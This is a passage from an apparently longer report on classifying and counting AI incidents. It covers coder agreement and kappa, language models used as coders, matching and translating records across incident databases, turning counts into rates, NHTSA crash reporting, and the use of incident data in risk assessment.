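The system's task scored 78%, which would be a good result for a single choice among seven answers but a poor one if the OECD treated each task as a separate yes-or-no question. It may have done so, because a system can perform several tasks, and where a criterion involved several questions, the OECD averaged the consistency of each answer. In that case, people who each ticked one task at random would score around 86%, because about six in seven would leave any given box empty.

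When asked whether a model was generative, meaning that it produces new content, 31% of respondents were uncertain or left the question blank. If the 80% consistency for this criterion covers only those who answered, then about 55% of all respondents gave the most common answer. The survey took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so people may find the question easier now. Context questions could be difficult too. For example, 25% of respondents were uncertain or gave no answer when asked whether people could opt out of a system.

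Small groups also make consistency look better than it is. When seven people choose among three answers at random, the most popular answer gets 53% of the votes on average, because chance usually puts one answer ahead. With 51 people, the figure is about 40%. An average of 56% for autonomy, across groups of these sizes, is therefore weak evidence of a shared understanding.

Respondents agreed more about specific applications than about general ones. The OECD rated consistency as high if more than 75% of respondents chose the same answer from two options, or more than 65% from three. Consistency was high on 14 of 24 criteria for the credit scorer, 11 for AlphaGo Zero, seven for the voice assistant and four for the recommendation engine. A voice assistant can set a timer or order groceries, so respondents may have had different uses in mind. The greater agreement about specific applications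 is mildly encouraging for incident reporting, because an incident involves one particular use.

Where answers varied, the OECD assumed that respondents needed in-depth knowledge of the application, and it based its warnings about hard-to-find information partly on this assumption. However, the warnings do not closely follow the survey results. Technical maturity has a warning despite its 68% consistency, while autonomy level and how developers built the model have no warning, although both had only 56% consistency. An authority that copied only the criteria without a warning into its incident form would still include two of the three least consistent ones. The survey also offered three answers on autonomy, whereas the published framework has four levels, so the OECD did not test the current version of that field.

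### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who guess will sometimes agree. Statisticians correct for this with a score called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which the coders gave the same answer. Chance agreement is the share on which they would be expected to agree if they had assigned answers at random, each using every answer as often as they actually did. A kappa of up to 0.20 is commonly called "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are arbitrary, and a level of agreement that is adequate for a research database may be too low for deciding which companies to inspect.

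The OECD did not publish kappas for its survey, but its figure for autonomy allows a rough estimate of a similar score. Suppose that in a large group 56% of people chose one answer and 22% chose each of the other two. The chance that two randomly selected people agree is 0.56² + 0.22² + 0.22², or 41%. People choosing among the three answers at random would agree 33% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a score of (0.41 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.12.

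Different assumptions would change this estimate. If the other 44% had all chosen the same answer, the score would be 0.26. The 56% is an average over seven systems, and variation between them would raise the score somewhat, because agreement between pairs rises faster than consistency does. The estimate also treats the three answers as equally likely by chance, whereas a true kappa would use the coders' actual answers across many systems. Even so, the score would probably be no better than "fair".

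Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare, as "serious incident" usually is. Suppose two officials sort the same 100 reports, and each calls ten of them serious. They give the same answer on 86 reports, but they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. Only three reports are called serious by both officials. If the authority investigated only serious incidents, seven of its ten cases would depend on which official had read the reports.

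### Why coders disagree

CSET ran a larger test in 2020 using four draft frameworks, including an early version of the OECD's. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 people in the United States made 1,831 classifications through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Aiken called a result consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same answer. With the early OECD version, 51% of the results were consistent.

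Autonomy was again difficult to classify. People using this version reached a consistent answer for only one of seven systems, the drug-interaction tool, which 76% rated as medium autonomy and the experts rated as low. A high agreement score therefore doesn't prove that the answer is right. Aiken gave accuracy less weight than consistency because the experts did not always agree among themselves.

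People who said they were familiar with AI were no more accurate than the rest. Eleven US government staff used the three simpler frameworks. They gave consistent answers on 57% of the impact ratings but only 29% of the autonomy ratings. The group was too small for firm conclusions, but its results suggest that the difficulty lies partly in the question itself.

The word "autonomy" can refer to different steps in a process. A credit-scoring system calculates a score without help, but a bank employee decides whether to grant the loan. People might rate the system's autonomy as high or low depending on which of these steps they consider. Aiken got better results from a framework whose levels were named after the step to look at ("action", "decision" and "perception") than from frameworks with labels such as "high" and "low".

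Other disagreements arise because a case fits several categories. *OECD Classification Framework: Lessons Learned* (OECD, 2021), a set of notes on early results from the CSET test, gives the example of a driverless public shuttle, which could belong to transport, public administration or recreation. A hiring tool used by a shop could be classified by its task or by the shop's industry. DoseDesk gives health advice, but the company using it is a retailer, so it too could be classified either way. Coders need a rule about which fact to use, because more information about DoseDesk would not settle the choice.

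News coverage may affect answers too. In Aiken's test, 64% of people thought the tool for rating face photographs posed a fundamental risk to human rights, although it only judged image quality. Aiken suggests they may have been thinking of wider concerns about facial recognition. Incident coders are particularly exposed to this influence because many work from press reports.

Researchers have published few agreement scores for coding real incidents. The team behind CSET's harm taxonomy repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. Paeth and colleagues report that these revisions reduced the variation between coders but did not eliminate it, partly because coders brought different cultural and personal experiences. They give no score, so readers cannot tell how much variation remains. The two MIT reviewers' score of 0.31 on severity is more informative, despite the small sample.

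Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, designed a form for AI security incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system. Two of them coded 16 incidents and used what they learned to improve the questions. Three of them then coded another five, with an average overlap of 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that coders share by the total number of different labels they use. The index does not correct for chance, so this result is not directly comparable with kappa. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. All three had helped create the form, so officials seeing it for the first time would probably agree less.

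### Language models as coders

Having people code every report twice is expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of the work. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with human coders. The task was to find incidents that matched two research questions, one about injuries involving autonomous vehicles and one about AI chatbots. This meant judging whether each incident involved the right subject and whether it involved the right kind of harmful event. An incident was a full match if both answers were yes. The table gives the average kappas.

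| Decision | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles: event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But it did much worse than people at identifying the event in the vehicle cases, and the overall score does not show this gap. Mengesha and colleagues used only three or four human coders per question and ran the model once. They also suspect that one coder may have seen the model's answers, because that coder and the model agreed perfectly on full matches for chatbots.

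Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* when classifying how organisations responded to incidents. Kappa was 0.76 between people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between a model and people. This can happen because people make different mistakes. If two people each independently depart from the usual answer in 10% of cases, they agree with each other about 81% of the time, while a coder who always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

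Bieringer and colleagues were less positive about language models. ChatGPT's overlap with their human coders was only about 0.55, and they concluded that models should do no more than support people. That advice now looks too cautious for questions with a few fixed answers, especially since current models are far more capable. However, none of these three studies published a score for agreement between models and people on autonomy level or severity, two of the hardest fields.

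Another check is to compare classifications from several models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes how three language models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or "out of scope". Cases on which all three agreed were treated as high-confidence and the rest as ambiguous. An authority could do the same and send only the ambiguous reports to human coders. This would save a great deal of work but miss any mistake that all three models made, and models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

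Errors in automated coding are especially harmful to comparisons when they affect some groups of reports more than others. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract companies' responses from news articles, then had a second model check 375 of the extracted statements. The second model rated 87% as faithful to the source. Most of the errors dropped a qualification, turning "the company says it disabled the feature" into "the company disabled the feature". The errors were concentrated in articles that were not in English, so a database coded this way could show differences between countries that were due only to the language of the articles.

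### Remedies and their costs

Written decision rules with worked examples can settle how to classify cases that fit several categories. For instance, coders might have to record the sector of the organisation using the system, so they would all put DoseDesk under retail. This rule is arbitrary, and someone looking for health incidents would also need to search by intended purpose. But coders would put similar products in the same category.

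Decision rules need testing too. Popchanovska and colleagues' taxonomy has one category for legal and regulatory action and another for financial remedies. One of its rules puts a regulator's fine in the first category only, but a worked example puts a $10 million fine in both. A coder who followed the rule would disagree with one who followed the example, even if both had read the instructions carefully. Giving a draft to people who did not write it would probably reveal such conflicts. After each later correction, someone must recode the older records or mark which version of the rules applied to them.

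Giving coders a summary of the definitions to consult as they work takes even less effort. In Aiken's test, people without one matched the experts on 43% of answers, compared with 51% across all the frameworks. Shorter menus may help too. Frameworks with three autonomy levels did better than one with four, but they also had shorter definitions, so it is unclear which difference helped more. Shorter menus also record less detail. If a form merged the OECD's medium and high levels, analysts could no longer tell whether a person had been able to stop the system.

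An "unknown" option prevents coders from guessing, but they may overuse it to save time, and a company may choose it to avoid an awkward admission. Authorities should publish how often people select it in each field. They should also keep it separate from "none of these", which means the coder knows the answer but the menu lacks it. When calculating agreement, analysts need to state how they treated unknown answers, because leaving out every case that one coder found too hard would inflate the score.

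It is often better not to ask coders for technical facts. Bieringer and colleagues recommend filling in these fields automatically from model cards. A provider could describe its model once in a public register, and every report about a product built on that model could copy the entry. Two officials would then no longer have to guess whether Larch 3 was generative.

An error in the register would spread to every report that used it, and perfect agreement would make the error harder to notice. Someone would have to check the entries and keep them up to date, and coders would still have to judge autonomy, harm and cause. A register also can't supply facts about a particular deployment, such as whether a pharmacy had let its assistant place orders without approval. Paeth and colleagues add that even developers may lack details about systems their customers have modified.

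For those fields, the most useful check is to have a second person code a sample of reports without seeing the first person's answers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, similarly recommend regular audits of incident databases for misclassification. An authority that received 2,000 reports a year could code 200 of them twice, which would add about a tenth to its coding work. Much smaller samples give only a rough estimate of how often coders agree. If two coders agree on 16 of 20 reports, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they agree on 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

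A random sample may contain few serious incidents, so the authority should also double-code every report near the legal threshold. It would help to store the passage each coder relied on and the coder's reasoning, as the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy does. A supervisor could then see whether two coders had noticed different facts, which better source material would fix, or had interpreted the same fact differently, which a clearer rule would fix.

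Authorities should publish the agreement score for each field, along with the number of cases, the type of coders and the version of the instructions. With a single score for the whole form, readers could not tell if coders agreed almost perfectly on the country but answered almost at random on autonomy. Publishing a low score may be embarrassing, but it would help researchers know not to rely much on small differences in that field, including differences in incident rates.

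### When agreement is too easy

An authority could get high agreement scores by making its categories very broad. Almost everyone would agree that DoseDesk's wrong dose involved "software" and caused "harm", but nobody could use those answers to prevent another one. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be detailed enough to be informative.

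Kappa detects only some of these cases. If coders put 95% of incidents in one category, the agreement expected by chance is very high, so a few disagreements will lower the score sharply. But kappa does not detect when a category combines incidents that need different responses. Coders might agree perfectly on "human error" while using it both for a parent who typed the wrong age and for an engineer who switched off a safety filter.

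Perfect agreement can also hide a choice about what to record. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer from Meta independently sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on every incident. Two involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. The taxonomy has one class for invented content and another for legal liability, and both coders chose liability because that was the consequence. An engineer who later searched for invented content would miss both cases. Separate fields for cause and consequence would avoid this, even if coders then disagreed more often about the cause.

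A field can instead have two levels of detail. For autonomy, coders could first record whether the system could act without a person's prior approval, then choose one of the OECD's four levels. The first answer separates the two lower levels from the two higher ones, and coders would probably agree on it more often than on the exact level. If the authority published an agreement score for each step, analysts could use the first answer for international comparisons and the exact level to study individual cases.

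## Combining reports and turning counts into rates

An analyst who wants to know whether pharmacy assistants are becoming safer has to combine files from several places, even if every coder classified DoseDesk's wrong dose the same way. The health regulator holds one file, the national AI authority holds another, and the AI Incident Database may hold a third that a volunteer wrote from a newspaper article. The analyst has to work out which reports concern the same event, translate their categories into a single set, and divide the number of incidents by the amount of use.

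### Matching reports of the same event

Counting reports instead of incidents can inflate a total several times over. According to Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), the AI Incident Database held more than 3,500 reports about 759 incidents in September 2024, or nearly five per incident. The public databases also overlap. When Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024, they found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Adding the two collections together would probably count those 25 incidents twice.

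To find matches, an analyst can start with pairs of reports that share a country and an approximate date, then compare the names, harms and descriptions. A strict rule will miss some matches, such as when the pharmacy writes "DoseDesk" and the newspaper writes "a chemist's chatbot", while a loose rule will treat the cases of two children who fell ill in the same week as the same incident. Because any rule will make some mistakes, it is safer to link reports and note the reason for each link than to merge them, so that someone can undo a wrong match later.

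Two reports can also share a fault without describing the same event, as the reports from countries A and B do. According to Paeth and colleagues, the AI Incident Database calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as one already in the database. Separate links for "same event" and "same fault" would distinguish the two relationships.

Incident records differ in how many events they cover. The AI Incident Database has entries for individual Tesla crashes and for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal ones. It also has entries for a single fake video of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and for whole Russian disinformation campaigns. Journalists often group such events without giving the details needed to tell them apart. An analyst can mark the broad record as containing the narrow ones, where they can be identified,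 and leave it out of any count of single events.

### Translating categories with a crosswalk

Agarwal and Nene found only six fields that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had in common: incident number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. The real overlap is smaller, because each database assigns its own incident numbers, so they can't be used to match records. The AI Incident Database also labels its deployers and developers "alleged", while AIAAIC does not. Copying both databases' entries into a column headed "developer" would therefore present allegations as fact.

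Agarwal and Nene then proposed a schema with 26 public fields and four hidden ones, which are hidden because they concern the person submitting the report. According to their mapping, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both cover five of the public fields. AIAAIC alone covers another 13, including the sector, the location and the name of the AI application, and the AI Incident Database alone covers two. Neither covers the remaining six, which are the application's version, the severity and cause of the incident, and harm to property, mental health and human rights.

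The number of shared fields fell from six to five because Agarwal and Nene first treated AIAAIC's "Description/links" column as a description and later as a link. This change is a good reason to write down every decision about how to classify a column.

The schema would make the databases easier to combine, and its version field is an improvement. But it has no fields for the underlying model, the autonomy level or the amount of use, so it could not link DoseDesk to Larch 3 or show how often either fails.

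To combine existing records, an analyst needs a crosswalk. The table below is one possible crosswalk from Agarwal and Nene's eight types of harm to the four groups in the OECD's definition of an incident.

| Agarwal and Nene's category | OECD group | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical; psychological | Harm to health | Whether the harm was to body or mind |
| Human rights | Violations of human rights and other legally protected rights | Little |
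| Property; economic; reputational; environmental | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Which of the four it was |
| Legal or regulatory | No clear equivalent | The whole category, unless the description reveals another harm |
| No matching type of harm | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing, but someone has to reread each description to find these cases |

Legal harm is difficult to translate between the two schemes because they define it differently. Agarwal and Nene define it as any legal or regulatory consequence of the incident, which would include a fine for the company that broke the law. The OECD defines it as a breach of someone's rights. A careless translation could therefore record the company at fault as the victim.

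Agarwal and Nene's mapping lists AIAAIC as recording economic and reputational harm, but AIAAIC puts both under "internal harms", alongside operational harm. These appear to be harms to the organisation involved, so a customer's lost savings may not be counted among them. An analyst who relied on the mapping might conclude that companies lose money from AI incidents but their customers rarely do.

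Analysts can usually translate detailed categories into broad ones, but they cannot recover the detail without going back to the source. The combined file should therefore keep each original answer beside its translation and mark whether the match was exact, broader, narrower or missing. It should also distinguish "unknown" from "not asked". If only country A's form asks about autonomy, a blank from country A means that the reporter skipped the question, but reports from country B will all be blank regardless of how autonomous the system was.

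### When the vocabulary changes

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other". An authority that still used such a list could see that "other" had grown, but not whether the growth came from chatbots, coding agents or voice-cloning software. Image classifiers would make up a much smaller share of its reports even if they had become more dangerous.

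New categories solve this problem but can create false trends. When the OECD made content generation a separate task in 2025, for example, coders began using it for some reports they would once have put under "interaction support". If an authority had 500 reports about interaction support in the last year of the old list and 360 in the first year of the new one, such reports would appear to have fallen by 28%.

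To check, the authority could reclassify 200 of the old reports under the new list. If 120 stayed in interaction support and 80 moved to content generation, only about 60% of the original 500 reports, or 300, would be comparable with the new figure, and the number of incidents would have risen by 20%. Health statisticians use the same method when the international classification of causes of death changes.

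The 60% would apply only to that authority and that year. Earlier chatbots may have produced less text, and another country may have different products. The old codes should therefore stay in the file permanently, along with the version of the list that coders used. A language model can now reclassify a whole archive quickly, but the results then depend on the model as well as the list. Repeating the work with a newer model would change some counts even though the incidents were the same, so the archive should record which model and instructions produced each code.

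Search terms go out of date too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, some found through service labels and others by searching incident titles for words such as "OpenAI", "GPT" and "LLM". Anyone repeating the search today would need to add the names of newer models, and might then mistake the extra matches from a longer list for a rise in incidents.

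### What gets into each database

The databases contain different events partly because they define incidents differently. In September 2024, the AIAAIC Repository had 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues", while the AI Incident Database had 759 incidents. Some of the difference is explained by AIAAIC's broader scope, which included smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. The AI Incident Database has roughly doubled in size since September 2024, as the MIT tracker now classifies about 1,600 of its incidents.

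Agarwal and Nene argue that neither event belongs in an AI incident database, because no AI application caused the harm. That is reasonable, but the OECD's definition includes indirect harm from developing AI, which arguably covers pollution from powering a model's training. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD's definition, although the 2024 version mentions intellectual property rights. An analyst would have to apply one definition to both sets of records before comparing the databases' totals.

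The databases' sources affect their contents at least as much. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's incidents by May 2024. The database's most cited news outlets were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. In AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents were in the United States, compared with 5.9% in China and 2.3% in India, which each have about four times as many people. American incidents are more likely to appear in newspapers that the databases' contributors read, and differences in AI use could hardly explain such a large gap.

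Well-known companies attract attention too. Tesla, Facebook and Google are the three organisations listed most often as deployers in the AI Incident Database. A reporter will write about a strange answer from Google, but a small firm like DoseDesk's supplier might make the same mistake for months without press coverage.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends on the press even more. The OECD thinks that incidents in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total. It also intends to accept submissions from the public, according to its article *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, which begins with a woman who lost €830,000 to criminals using AI-generated images and videos of Brad Pitt. Her story made the news because of the film star and the sum of money. France recorded more than 130,000 online scams in 2023, and it is unclear how many used AI.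 A database built from news stories will include the Brad Pitt case but miss nearly all of the ordinary ones.

News coverage can also make a growing problem seem to shrink. The first case of a pharmacy chatbot recommending an adult dose for a child would probably be national news, but the fiftieth might not be. A monitor that relies on news reports could therefore record fewer cases in a year when more children fell ill.

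Official reports depend less on journalists, but they reflect the law's thresholds and exemptions. Combining them with press reports can help find missing events, but the result is not a representative sample because it misses events that are too small to require an official report and not interesting enough for the press to cover.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports in a database is the product of four quantities:

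reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents noticed × share of those reported

Only the second of these is a measure of safety. Suppose that in one year people use pharmacy assistants three times as much, the assistants become half as likely to give a harmful answer, and a new law doubles the share of incidents that companies report. The number of reports triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), even though the assistants have become twice as safe.

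Incident counts can rise sharply when use grows. Chen and colleagues found in Microsoft's records that incidents in generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute the rise to the millions of people who started using the models. Microsoft's policy kept them from publishing the counts, and they give no figures for requests or users, so readers cannot tell whether an individual request became more or less likely to fail.

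In this study, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools designed for other kinds of service.

This difference could reverse a comparison. If each type of service had 1,000 incidents and a company counted only those that monitors detected, it would record 617 for generative AI and 863 for the others, so generative AI would seem to have 29% fewer. The gap would be smaller if the monitors would eventually have caught some of the incidents that people reported first. False alarms would also partly offset the error, since they made up 11.0% of the generative AI incidents and 3.8% of the rest.

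Most of these incidents were unlike DoseDesk's. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, about half involved poor performance, such as slow responses, and more than a third were failed deployments. Only 14.5% were "invalid inference", the category closest to a wrong dose. Users often discover these cases, because a harmful answer can be prompt and fluent and so trigger no alarm. For wrong answers, the share that only a person notices is therefore probably well above 38.3%.

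When two collections overlap, an analyst can estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose a regulator has recorded 60 incidents in which pharmacy assistants made harmful errors, a consumer group has recorded 50, and 20 appear in both lists. The consumer group found 20 of the regulator's 60 incidents, or a third. If its 50 incidents are also a third of all incidents, the total is 150. The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so about 60 are in neither.

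This method, which biologists use to count fish and birds, works only if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases rarely meet that condition because they draw on the same newspapers. A famous case will be in all of them, so the overlap is too large and the estimate of missing incidents too low. The method also depends on recognizing when entries on both lists describe the same case. If the analyst missed ten of the 20 shared cases, the estimated total would double to 300.

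### Two countries and two autonomy levels

An overall rate can give the wrong answer even when reporting is complete and usage figures are accurate. In this hypothetical example, two countries each had 40 million sessions with AI systems in a year. For simplicity, each session had either low or high autonomy.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy: incidents | 10 | 36 |
| Low autonomy: sessions | 10 million | 30 million |
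| Low autonomy: rate per million | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| High autonomy: incidents | 90 | 36 |
| High autonomy: sessions | 30 million | 10 million |
| High autonomy: rate per million | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| All sessions: rate per million | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Country A has a lower incident rate than country B at each autonomy level but a higher rate overall, with 2.5 incidents per million sessions against 1.8. A's overall rate is higher because three quarters of its sessions have high autonomy, and in both countries incidents are about three times as common in those sessions as in other sessions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. B's lower overall rate reflects people's caution in using agents and doesn't show that its systems are safer.

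One remedy is to calculate what each country's rate would be if both had the same mix of use. Together, the two countries had 40 million sessions at each level, so the shared mix is an even split. With that mix, A's rate would be 2.0 per million and B's would be 2.4. This "standardised" rate is a fairer single figure for a headline, but it doesn't show which level has the problem.

The remedy depends on correct coding. For example, officials in country B might record 12 of their 36 high-autonomy incidents as low-autonomy, perhaps because a person had technically been able to stop the system. B would then report 24 incidents in 10 million high-autonomy sessions, or 2.4 per million, and would falsely appear safer than A at that level. Its low-autonomy rate would rise from 1.2 to 1.6, and its standardised rate would fall to 2.0, the same as A's, hiding the real difference between the countries.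 B's overall rate would stay at 1.8, so checking the totals would not reveal the mistake.

The error distorts the rates so much because it affects the incident count but not the session count. A company's software may record each session's autonomy level automatically, while an official chooses the level for an incident report after reading a description. If B had also counted a third of its high-autonomy sessions as low, its high-autonomy rate would have remained 3.6. Authorities should take the level for both counts from the same record where they can, or at least apply the same rule to both.

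Small counts also make these rates uncertain. Country A's ten incidents are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million low-autonomy sessions, so the difference between 1.0 and 1.2 could easily be due to chance. An analyst could conclude from these data that A's poor overall result comes from its mix of use, but not that its low-autonomy systems are definitely safer.

Characteristics other than autonomy can also have this effect. If country A's systems mostly gave medical advice and country B's mostly recommended films, the comparison would need a separate rate for each task too. Each extra division leaves fewer incidents in each group, so analysts have to choose the few characteristics that affect risk most.

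### Vehicle crashes in the United States

Road safety has a standard description of autonomy and several years of mandatory reports that use it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The order requires certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which run from 16 June 2025 until April 2028.

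The order uses the levels of driving automation defined by SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system does not need anyone ready to take over in the conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system could drive anywhere. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems.

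| | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| Report by the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, or with less if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Nothing further |
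| Crash reports expected per year | 5,425 | 3,704 |

The expected numbers come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about what the order costs the 106 companies named in it. The companies must report crashes they hear about from any source, including customers and the press, even if they have not confirmed them. They must also update a five-day report when they learn something important. NHTSA expects about 445 updates a year, so a researcher who counted every submission as a crash would overstate the total by about 5%.

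The automation level separates crashes in which a person was supposed to be watching the road from those in which the system was doing all the driving. Without it, an investigator might group a crash in which a driver ignored a Level 2 warning with one in which an empty self-driving taxi made an error at a junction. The level also helps researchers find similar products from different manufacturers, because all the companies use the same published definitions. This is not yet true of the OECD's autonomy levels.

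Even so, the two totals are not comparable. The total for automated driving includes crashes that led only to a tow or minor damage, which nobody has to report for Level 2. To compare the totals, a researcher would first have to keep only the crashes that meet one of the four shared conditions, such as an airbag deployment. The data also group Levels 3 to 5 together, which combines cars that need a driver on standby with cars that have no driver. NHTSA asks for the exact level only in follow-up investigations.

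According to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies filing under earlier versions of the order sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or automated driving systems as Level 2. Country B's officials made the same error. NHTSA is still working with the companies to correct their reports.

The largest gap is in exposure data, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. If two robotaxi firms each reported 40 crashes, one might have had two per million miles and the other ten. The problem is even greater when comparing levels of automation, because Level 2 systems are already in millions of privately owned cars. Readers cannot tell from the published data whether driver assistance is safer per mile than automated driving, or whether either is safer than an ordinary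 driver.

Companies also differ in how much they know about their vehicles' crashes. Automated vehicles usually send their makers detailed data after a crash, but the manufacturer of a Level 2 car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection could report more crashes simply because it is aware of more. Ranking manufacturers by these counts would penalise those that monitor their cars most closely.

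NHTSA matches reports of the same incident better than the AI incident databases do. It gives each report a permanent number and a version number, and adds a "Same Incident ID" to reports of the same crash. It derives that ID partly from the vehicle's identification number, so the link may be missing or wrong when a company omits or mistypes that number. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version of the automation system confidential. When NHTSA agrees, outsiders cannot tell whether crashes became more common after a software update.

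The 2025 amendment to the order added the threshold for property damage and ended most duplicate reporting, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the vehicles had improved. NHTSA publishes the older data separately. It also rejected a proposal to change the 30-second rule, partly because the change would make trends harder to compare.

Several organisations and members of the public commented on the order in spring 2026, and NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged. The agency described the order as an early-warning system for safety defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work. This is a fair defence of the current design, because an investigator can look into a suspicious crash without knowing how many miles vehicles drove safely.

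A permanent regulation may also require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* quotes the agency's plan to consider this requirement, and NHTSA was still planning the rule in May 2026. Because a manufacturer may sell both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, NHTSA would need each company's mileage at each level, and preferably on each type of road, to avoid the mistake in the two-country example.

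## Using incident data to assess the risk of a system

Crash counts can help an investigator decide which car to examine, but a company deciding whether to release a product needs to know how often it is likely to fail and how much harm a failure would do. In a risk assessment, an organisation identifies what could go wrong with a system, estimates how likely and how serious each failure is, and decides what to do about it. Incident data can help with four steps of a risk assessment, though the main standards and laws use different names for them.

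| Step | What incident data add | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find hazards | Failures of similar systems | Risk identification | Map | Article 9 |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Rates and recorded harm | Risk analysis | Map, Measure | Article 9 |
| Test safeguards | Failures that a safeguard stopped or missed | Risk treatment | Measure, Manage | Article 9 |
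| Decide when to reassess | New kinds of incident and rising rates | Monitoring and review | Manage | Articles 9 and 72 |

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is voluntary international guidance that builds on ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, has the same text.

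The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also offers voluntary guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes public incident reports and past uses of AI in similar contexts among the evidence for judging how likely an impact is and how large it would be. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

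Article 9 of the EU AI Act is a binding rule that requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, using data they collect after sale under Article 72, which covers post-market monitoring. Article 9 is among the postponed high-risk rules. Article 72, like Article 73, kept its original date but probably has little practical effect yet.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 requires providers to analyse their data but does not specify a method. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not specify one either. An assessor therefore has to choose which past incidents to use and how to estimate risk from them.

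### Hazards that developers overlook

Developers tend to list the hazards of their own products that they see in their work. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers name with the harms in incident records. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still contained the template's request for details. From the completed sections they extracted 37,401 mentions of risks, many of which developers had copied from other cards.

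Rao and colleagues then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort these mentions and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories.

| Category | Share of risks developers named | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
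| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

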